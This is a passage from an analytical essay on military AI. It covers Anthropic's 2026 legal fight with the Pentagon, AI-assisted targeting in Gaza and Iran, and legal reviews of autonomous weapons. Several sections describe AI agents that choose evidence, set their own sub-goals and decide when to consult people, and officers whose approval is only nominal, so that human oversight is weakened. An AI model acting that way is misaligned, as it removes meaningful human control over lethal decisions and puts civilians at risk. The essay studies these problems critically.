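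Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered national security systems. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

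The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it therefore had to bring two cases, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

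The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could do neither, because a deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

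On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 supply-chain law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk the law covers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had earlier called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported.

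Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges took key parts of their reading from a dictionary, while Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

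Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it "during an active military conflict". That conflict was the war with Iran, in which American forces reportedly used Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work.

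Even a complete victory in court for Anthropic would not restore the two bans, because the Pentagon could still refuse to sign a contract that includes them. The courts are deciding whether the government may punish a company for insisting on such terms.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" today, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He did not argue that a machine must never decide to kill. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei added that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained troops. This objection seems closer to the case for human judgment, but it also concerns what machines can do, so better machines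 or better oversight could answer it.

Anthropic would have much less reason to keep its ban if tests over towns full of decoys and jamming showed that a future model mistook ambulances for rocket launchers half as often as trained crews do. Those results would not weaken Christof Heyns's objection, because he held that a person must deliberately decide to use force against another person.

The two positions also differ on weapons that are not aimed at people. If a language model controlled a ship's gun and fired only at incoming missiles, the argument from dignity would not apply, but Anthropic's would, because an unreliable model could miss a missile or shoot at an airliner.

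A standard built on reliability has to specify a tolerable error rate, the conditions under which testers measure it, and who decides whether a model has passed. Testers would also have to repeat the tests for each release, since a new Claude model completely replaces the old one. A standard built on the claim that machines should never decide to kill needs no error rate or tests, since no test result can lift the ban, but it has to define which decisions people must make.

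In the negotiations over weapons, Amodei's stated reason was reliability, but he has given other reasons elsewhere. In an essay in January, he called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Greater accuracy would not address that concern, because a would-be dictator could still command an army of perfectly accurate machines. He also objects to domestic mass surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable model would make such surveillance worse.

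The ban on autonomous weapons is also narrow. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and describes the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracy. His statement lists operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. An officer could apparently approve forty targets ranked by Claude, with only a glance at each, without breaking Anthropic's terms.

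### Commander or vendor

The Pentagon's case is mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Officers who plan around Claude need to know that they will be allowed to use it.

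As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A crew with 67 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call, and few people would want a company employee to make the decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

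This is a good argument against giving a supplier a role during operations, but it is less persuasive against a supplier that refuses, before anyone signs, to sell its product for a particular purpose. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The distinction is less clear for general-purpose software. The same model can summarise an intelligence report or pick a target, so the buyer has to promise not to use an ability it has already received.

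The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the banned uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". If so, the bans would have restricted the military little in early 2026, and the Pentagon was fighting mainly over the principle. Still, "human involvement" could mean as little as a person switching the weapon on.

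### Lawful according to whom?

The Pentagon wanted the law, rather than Anthropic's terms, to set the limits. This did not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about what the law forbids, even for domestic surveillance. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. Both statements can be true if the two men mean different things by "mass surveillance". A contract for all lawful uses would seem to allow the purchases that worried Amodei.

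Disagreement about weapons also divides states and scholars. If a language model picked the targets for the munition over the town, Jensen and Sari might accept an attack that the ICRC would consider unlawful.

In practice, "any lawful use" means any use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful. The scope of the clause can also expand without renegotiation. If government lawyers adopted a looser reading of the rules on precautions, every contract with the clause would cover the newly permitted attacks.

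Anthropic's worry about reliability might also be a legal objection. If Claude is as unreliable as Amodei says, using it to choose targets over a town could violate the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, and so fall outside "lawful use". But the Pentagon would also be the one to assess that, and Anthropic would probably never learn of the assessment.

Neither side is a good arbiter. Anthropic answers to its owners and customers and has no authority to decide how a country fights. The Pentagon is accountable to the president and Congress, but it is judging weapons it wants to use. An outside rule could be a treaty, which the ICRC and Shany and Shereshevsky favour. An act of Congress, such as the Senate committee's draft on human judgment, would be quicker and would answer the Pentagon's point about elected government, since voters also elect Congress. But it would bind only the United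 States and leave Americans to check compliance.

### A usage policy as a limit on force

Anthropic's policy rests on contract law. Much of the military's use of Claude ran through partner companies' platforms, and those companies were the ones that had agreed to the policy. Anthropic can also loosen its terms, as it did for national security customers, and a customer can switch to another vendor. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater".

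Amodei gave the ethical reason for the limits, which is that current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk. This reason is serious, and Anthropic is well placed to give it because a developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not. In an email of 15 January, Amodei based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A public standard could use that knowledge by requiring developers to hand over their test results, whoever sets the limits.

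No technical safeguard enforced the two bans. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". In principle, Anthropic could train a model to refuse certain tasks, which would be a technical safeguard. The Pentagon feared this, and told the court that Anthropic might build in restrictions that the department could not monitor. The Pentagon cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

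Nobody outside the Pentagon checked compliance. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, but those tests examine the model's behavior and cannot show how an officer later uses it. If a contractor had connected Claude to the munition over the town, Anthropic could not have seen the prompts. The public knows even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the companies' dealings with the military that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

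Anthropic could therefore do little except ask how Claude was being used. According to Michael, one of its executives asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

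## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons did not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Israel has used software to help find targets in Gaza, and the United States has done so in Iran. Both militaries say that people check the targets. But a person can approve every strike and still exercise little judgment, either because the software produces targets faster than anyone can examine them or because the target's file omits a crucial fact.

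### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call. Dawn reports that his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the story because the sources were anonymous, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list of these targets at one point held as many as 37,000 names.

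In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers said the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in less than nine days without sleep, while spending an hour on each name would take more than 18 years of full-time work.

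Checking that the target is male catches only cases in which the software has picked a woman by mistake, so it would miss a male civil defence worker wrongly picked because his habits resemble a militant's.

The sources also said that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time, but it is unclear what this figure measures. Gaza has about 2.3 million people. If, purely for illustration, 30,000 of them were militants and Lavender had wrongly flagged one in ten of everyone else, the list would have contained about 227,000 civilians, six times its reported length. So the figure presumably means that about nine in ten of the people on the list were militants. Nobody has independently validated it, so it cannot reliably show that the other 3,700 were civilians. The army also did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Faris (2026) included an estimate of this kind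 in earlier versions of *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* but later withdrew it.

Automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Heller describes, may have been especially strong here. If the 90% figure is right, an officer who approves every name without checking it will be correct nine times out of ten and may never learn of the mistakes. One source told the Guardian that colleagues had all lost people on 7 October, and that the work was easier because the machine "did it coldly".

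Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes the same newspaper's sources as saying that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to sign off on it. After 7 October, the sources said, their superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. Better training might reduce automation bias, but reviewers still could not read an intelligence file in 20 seconds.

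The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the story in a statement to the Guardian, calling Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denying that it uses any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

The two accounts disagree about what Lavender is. They could both be right about the review, because the statement describes what the rules require and the officers described what they did. The statement gives no review times. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points more to speed than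 to accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

The accounts also differ on proportionality. Faris cites reports that the army's protocols allowed strikes on senior militants to kill up to 100 civilians. An allowance set by rank would replace the judgment the law requires, because nobody would have to consider what killing a particular man at a particular time would achieve, or who else was in the building. The IDF says that commanders assess each target individually and do not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

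### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is an AI decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how its users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Officials say humans still approve every target, according to Newser.

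Newswav's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150* puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at 1,000. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten review teams working in parallel without a break would have about 14 minutes for each target. The military would need 42 teams to spend an hour on each target and 167 to spend four hours.

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so the 14 minutes is only an illustration. Officials had also been developing possible targets in Iran for years, and could have done much of the checking before the war. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that some of the intelligence was several years old, and that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Early checking helps only if someone later rechecks the information that can go out of date.

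Suppose a team has 14 minutes for a building listed as part of a naval base. Sari's four verification tasks give it plenty to do:

- **Gathering information:** find the newest image of the building and compare it with the one in the file.
- **Assessing reliability:** find out who classified the building as military, when, and on what evidence.
- **Applying the legal definition:** establish what the building is used for now.
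- **Confirming identity:** check that the coordinates match the building in the file.

The team must also estimate how many civilians will be inside or nearby at the planned hour, and decide whether a smaller weapon or a different time would endanger fewer of them. Fourteen minutes would be enough time to compare two images if both were at hand, but not to watch the building for a day to see who goes in. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of the work.

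Software could make this easier by blocking a target from being submitted for approval if the latest image was more than a few months old, or if the building's surroundings had changed since someone classified it. Automating these checks, which computers do well, would leave the officer more of the 14 minutes to consider the civilians.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children. A UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times notes that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until it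 was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that it had its own website.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. President Trump blamed Iran, but CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* reported a preliminary American assessment that the United States was "likely" responsible and had not meant to hit a school. In July the Associated Press reconstructed the strike and reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that at least one American missile had hit the school. The administration had not directly accepted blame, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

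It is less certain why the missile hit the school. The preliminary assessment mentioned outdated intelligence as a possible cause. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the building itself was the intended target and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. Outdated intelligence could still be the cause, since planners could have targeted the building believing that it still belonged to the base.

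The role of AI is the least certain part. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Semafor's sources blamed humans. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. The inquiry is unpublished, and the question remains unresolved.

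These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone may have listed the building in a database years ago, when it was part of the base. Maven may have recommended it as a target because of that entry, and an officer may have approved the recommendation. People would then have made both the original mistake and the final decision, and the software would have passed the mistake on to the officer.

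In that case, more time would have helped only if the officer had used it to look beyond the file. Semafor points out that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. If the cause was an old database entry, that criticism is hard to answer, because the school was not hidden and the campaign's planners had years to look.

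### When the list outgrows the reviewers

Faris, a researcher at the University of Anbar in Iraq, set out in October 2026 to find which features of military AI weaken human control. The article compares individual Israeli and Iranian systems within five groups, sorted by function: generating targets, intercepting missiles, assisting a shooter's aim, flying as autonomous drones or swarms, and carrying out cyber and information operations. It rates each system low, moderate or high on five indicators, such as human oversight and accuracy, and states its confidence in each rating. It describes a sixth indicator, legal compliance, without rating it.

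The groups matter because the same rating can mean different things. Lavender and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence both score low on human oversight. Iron Dome has only seconds to shoot at rockets, and it follows rules that people set in advance, so asking an officer to deliberate over each shot would not protect more civilians. Lavender's targets are people, and no incoming rocket forces a decision within seconds. The Israeli SMASH rifle sight scores high on oversight although it controls when the rifle fires, because a soldier picks the target and the sight can only hold the shot back.

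From this Faris concludes that autonomy is a poor guide to where control fails, since Lavender is among the least autonomous of these systems yet shows the worst documented loss of control. Faris proposes looking instead at the ratio between the number of options a system generates and the time people need to examine them. The army can generate more targets by buying more chips, but a team of reviewers can examine only so many in a shift. When the list gets too long for the team, either some targets go unused, or each gets less time, or the army turns the review into a checklist or passes it to more junior staff. In the last two cases the army still records a human decision for every target, which Faris calls "nominal authorisation".

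Suppose a careful review takes two hours and the software proposes 100 targets a day, the reported maximum for an Israeli system that Faris calls Besorah. The army would need 200 hours of review a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. If an upgrade doubles the output and the army adds no reviewers, each target gets one hour. A second doubling would cut that to 30 minutes without any change to the approval rule.

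The ratio is useful because an inspector could measure it. Faris's abstract presents it as the limit on human control, but in the article he calls it a possible limit, with no universal threshold, and acknowledges that command pressure, staffing and the rules of engagement may matter as much. The ratio also does not capture the failure in the Minab strike, since a reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad file.

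Faris proposes seventeen mechanisms, most of which regulate pace and records more than autonomy. These are the ones most relevant to target lists:

| Mechanism | What an inspector would look at | Faris's view of feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap on proposed targets, tied to the number of certified reviewers | Automatic count of proposals per reviewer-hour | High |
| A minimum time per target, during which the software withholds the next one | Timestamps from a sample of reviews | High |
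| A display of the main reasons for each proposal | Whether an auditor can reconstruct past decisions | High |
| Preservation of targeting logs | Audit of whether the logs are complete and unaltered | Moderate |
| Access for independent technical investigators after serious civilian harm | Whether the state granted or refused it | Low to moderate |

A minimum review time of 30 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets in Iran would have required 21 teams working for 24 hours. Commanders with only ten teams would have had to strike fewer than half the targets that day or find more reviewers. An officer could still let the 30 minutes pass without thinking about the target, but the minimum would remove the incentive to rush.

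Faris gives the highest feasibility ratings to mechanisms that a defence ministry could adopt by itself, and one of the lowest to outside investigators. The easiest reforms would therefore still leave the army to check its own work.

The evidence behind the comparison is thin. One person made all the ratings from published sources. Much of the material on Lavender comes from the reporting by +972 and the Guardian, so the article does not independently confirm the 20-second figure. Faris found no Iranian target-generation system to assess, but Iran may have one that nobody has leaked. Armies will look worse if journalists can investigate them, so Faris refuses to rank the two countries on overall capability or legal compliance. The comparison supports keeping logs more strongly than it supports any conclusion about which army reviews its targets more carefully.

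### Judgment before the decision to strike

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) thinks that some new systems would leave officers with little to judge even if they had plenty of time. Her paper, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, focuses on agents built on large language models, especially those that combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle. In such an agent, the model turns an instruction into a plan, carries it out with tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and repeats the process until it reaches the goal.

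One of her examples is a commander who says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and tells the agent to find out which. Four features make the agent good at this:

- **Initiative:** it can send another drone to look without asking anyone, and decides when to consult a person.
- **Interpretation:** it works out what the order means, and which source to believe when a camera and a patrol report disagree.
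- **Goal-directedness:** it breaks the order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as the situation develops.
- **Dynamic memory:** it may accept a lower level of confidence because it recalls that the shade of trees changed a vehicle's colour last time.

By the time the officer receives an answer with reasons attached, the AI agent has decided which evidence to collect, which to rely on and how much is enough. Davidovic argues that these choices usually explain why a strike hits one target and not another. Her minimum standard is that a person's judgment must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. She thinks the officer's approval does not meet this standard when an agent has made the most important choices.

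Davidovic accepts that humans need not control every step, but she does not think the judgment of the people who design and test the agent is enough. She thinks an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from its own past moves too far from what its developers or commander intended. Supervising the agent as it works would not solve this, she argues, because no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI system and would end up judging whether that system worked rather than whether the target is lawful.

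The most important objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this officer with a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but they leave out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but what the police chose to pass on explains the mistake.

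The comparison with a prosecutor fits Minab well, since the school's wall and website would be the alibi, and an officer who saw only an old entry for a naval building would be in the prosecutor's position. But it fits whether or not AI was involved, because commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, and older software filters evidence too. Davidovic answers that earlier systems followed goals and thresholds that people had fixed in advance, whereas a language model interprets even the instruction about when to ask for help. That difference is real, though perhaps one of degree. A prosecutor can also ask the police for the whole file, and an officer with the time and authority to open the raw intelligence still has a judgment to make. The argument is therefore strongest where the officer has neither.

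It is also partly a prediction. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, and she finds no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, the battle-management system she uses as her model, has one at its centre. She has good reason to expect them, since Hegseth's January strategy calls for agents in the kill chain.

Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She prefers better testing, limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome, and safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. Such safeguards would partly address her worry about initiative. For example, ordinary code could stop the agent whenever two sources disagreed about whether a building was civilian, so that a person would decide.

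She also warns governments not to rely mainly on human judgment for safety where it can have no real effect, because a final signature would be "window dressing". That is a fair criticism of a 20-second check, but armies could improve the check instead of abandoning it, by sending reviewers targets more slowly and showing them the evidence.

### Would a rule for autonomous weapons apply?

Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapon systems under the definitions most states use, because people approve the targets and launch the attacks. They therefore fall outside the ICRC's proposed treaty, the Pentagon's senior review and even CSIS's broader definition.

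A treaty could try to cover these systems by treating nominal approval as no approval. If the officer only confirms that the target is a man, one could argue that the machine selected the target. But whether Lavender counted as an autonomous weapon would then depend on how long an officer looked at the screen, and might change from one shift to the next. An army could hardly review a weapon before buying it if the weapon's legal category depended on how officers later used it. Investigators could apply the test after an attack if they had the logs.

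Strict rules that cover only autonomous weapons might make the problem worse. An army forbidden to let a drone choose its own target could add an "approve" button and give each officer several hundred targets a day. This would avoid the treaty's restrictions while adding little human judgment.

Existing law covers these attacks because the duty to verify a target applies regardless of the software used to propose it. States have not agreed on the minimum this duty requires when software generates the target list, and negotiators in Geneva have deleted a clause on human review of targets from their draft.

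A standard for human judgment could fill the gap by requiring that reviewers see the age and source of the intelligence, that the pace of proposals match the number of reviewers, and that the army keep a record of both. After a strike like the one in Minab, an outside investigator could use that record to find out whether Maven had proposed the school, how old the file was and how long the officer had spent on it.

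## Weapons reviews, testing and certification

A weapons review is meant to catch problems before anyone is killed, whereas records of a strike can help investigators only afterward. The review duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies in peacetime as well as in war, so government lawyers can reject or restrict a weapon years before a soldier uses it.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a driverless vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages targets by itself. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. It does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather.

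In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes the four steps that reviewers usually follow:

1. They decide whether the vehicle is a weapon, or another "means or method of warfare" that needs a review.
2. They look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it.
3. They check it against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can aim at a specific military target.
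4. They apply national policy, which may be stricter than the law.

The vehicle would probably pass a traditional review, since machine guns are lawful and no treaty bans autonomous weapons. In such a review, reviewers consider only a weapon's normal or expected use and leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander. That makes sense for a rifle, but engineers have built part of the commander's work into the vehicle's software, so Copeland proposes an additional "functional review". For each targeting task, reviewers would identify the legal rule that governs it and the standard the software must meet. They would then test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and decide how much human control the vehicle needs in each.

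Reviews often end in conditional approval. Reviewers could approve the vehicle for slow driving on firm ground in good weather and give commanders those conditions as a checklist. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) report in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* that the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. A condition becomes a technical safeguard only if engineers build it in, for example by making the gun lock above a certain speed. Otherwise, a unit in a hurry can ignore it.

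Article 36 requires only a legal review, so a reviewer who believes that no machine should decide to kill would have to find a legal basis for that belief, perhaps in the Martens Clause. Buchan thinks state practice does not support treating the clause as a separate test.

The duty to review weapons under Article 36 covers some software that falls outside the definitions of autonomous weapons. On a common reading, a means of warfare includes equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects an army's offensive capability. Buchan concludes that Lavender qualifies, even though people make the final decision. Two other Israeli programs also qualify: Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not qualify. Article 36 could therefore require a legal review of programs that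 generate target lists, but it binds neither Israel nor the United States. Both countries review weapons anyway, though the US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so it is unclear whether it would require a review of Maven.

### Who reviews, and who sees the result

Each state chooses its own procedure for reviewing weapons. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser can carry out the review. Buchan doubts that a commander could properly review complex AI, because reviewers have to understand how engineers trained and tested the system. Boulanin and Verbruggen collected descriptions of national procedures from defence authorities, and three of these descriptions show how much the procedures vary.

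| Country | Who reviews | Force of the result | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Commission of six defence ministry members, including a military doctor | Advisory, though the ministry usually follows it | People who need to know, although the file is unclassified |
| Germany | Steering group of defence ministry departments | Binding unless overruled, but not a final decision on whether to buy | Depends on the case |
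| Netherlands | Commission, first set up in 1978 | Binding on the armed forces once the minister approves it | Government employees who need to know |

All three bodies belong to the ministry that wants the weapon, but they can still be useful. The Belgian commission, for example, can run its own tests and consult academics. It based its recommendation on how far away users should stand on studies in which non-lethal projectiles were fired at dummies.

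Few countries are known to conduct weapons reviews at all. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the number at fewer than 20, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia-Pacific region. That figure is old, though Buchan still relied on it in 2026, and some states may conduct reviews without saying so. Even if all of those countries were parties to the protocol, they would be only about one in nine of its 175 members.

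A state that buys a weapon abroad must also review it and cannot rely on the seller's assessment. Boulanin and colleagues point out that this is a problem for countries without an arms industry, which may lack engineers who can question the manufacturer.

The ICRC thinks the duty to review also follows from the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which binds every state. Buchan agrees but considers this a narrower duty. It would require a review before an army fields a weapon, but not while engineers are studying or developing it, and the review would cover only humanitarian law. The United States says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

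States have good reasons to keep review results secret. An enemy who read a review of the driverless vehicle would know to attack in the rain. Dutch reviews may also contain operational information and manufacturers' trade secrets. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a review was careful or a formality. Buchan notes that it has led to doubts about whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all. France has suggested that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices. That would help a country that wants to start reviewing weapons, but it would not show whether a particular weapon should have been approved.

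### A weapon that changes after its review

A review describes a weapon as it was when the reviewers examined it. Boulanin and colleagues list four generally recognised reasons to review a weapon: a state acquires it for the first time, takes on a new legal obligation, modifies the weapon sufficiently, or learns something new about its performance or effects. It is hard to judge when a software change is sufficient to require a new review. Boulanin and colleagues quote two other scholars, who ask whether a missile is a new weapon, or the same one with better software, after an upgrade adds a neural network that helps it identify targets more accurately.

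Buchan would require a new review after any "material" change. A program that passively defends a state's own networks would need one if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia goes further and wants reviews to continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life. Under Copeland's model, called the functional review, lawyers would advise the designers from the start, decide on legality before use, and then monitor the weapon in service. In March 2024 the Australian military planned to try out this model over the next 12 to 24 months.

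The amount of code changed in an update is a poor guide to its legal effect. Engineers could edit a single number to let an armed vehicle fire at 90% confidence instead of 95%, which might endanger more civilians than completely rewriting its steering software. Retraining can also improve a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate in rare cases. It would be better to rerun the same tests after every update and start a new legal review whenever the results change noticeably. Testers would have to keep some of the test scenarios secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass them.

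A weapon that learns in the field is even harder to review. Boulanin and colleagues describe how future weapons could partly reset their own parameters during or after each mission, using the data they have just collected. The weapon in use would then differ from the one that lawyers approved. Several states consider it unlawful to use a weapon that can learn to override limits set by its commander. As of 2021, states had paid much less attention to milder forms of learning, such as retraining between missions. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when a learning system needs another review.

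The simplest rule would be to freeze the software before deployment and treat every retrained version as unreviewed. This would be a military disadvantage, because an enemy may change its camouflage faster than lawyers and testers can review retrained software.

### Testing for surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I and customary law both forbid attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An autonomous weapon aimed at people must therefore recognise surrender, or the army must keep it away from anyone who might surrender.

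In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to a drone that was spotting targets for an American battleship. An operator watching the drone's video could see that they were surrendering, but nobody watches the video from Buchan's vehicle before it fires.

The dispute about delegation determines what reviewers have to test. Boulanin and colleagues explain that if a machine may apply the law itself, reviewers examine whether it can do so, but if only people may apply the law, reviewers examine whether the design helps or hinders them. For the vehicle, the first approach means testing how well the software recognises surrender, and the second means testing whether an operator gets a clear enough picture in time to stop the gun.

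Under the first approach, the duty might become requirements like these:

- The vehicle recognises raised hands, a dropped rifle and a white flag, including in darkness, in smoke and when the person is partly hidden.
- It stops if the person surrenders after it has chosen them as a target.
- It holds fire or asks an operator when the signs are ambiguous.
- It wrongly attacks fewer than a stated share of the people who surrender.

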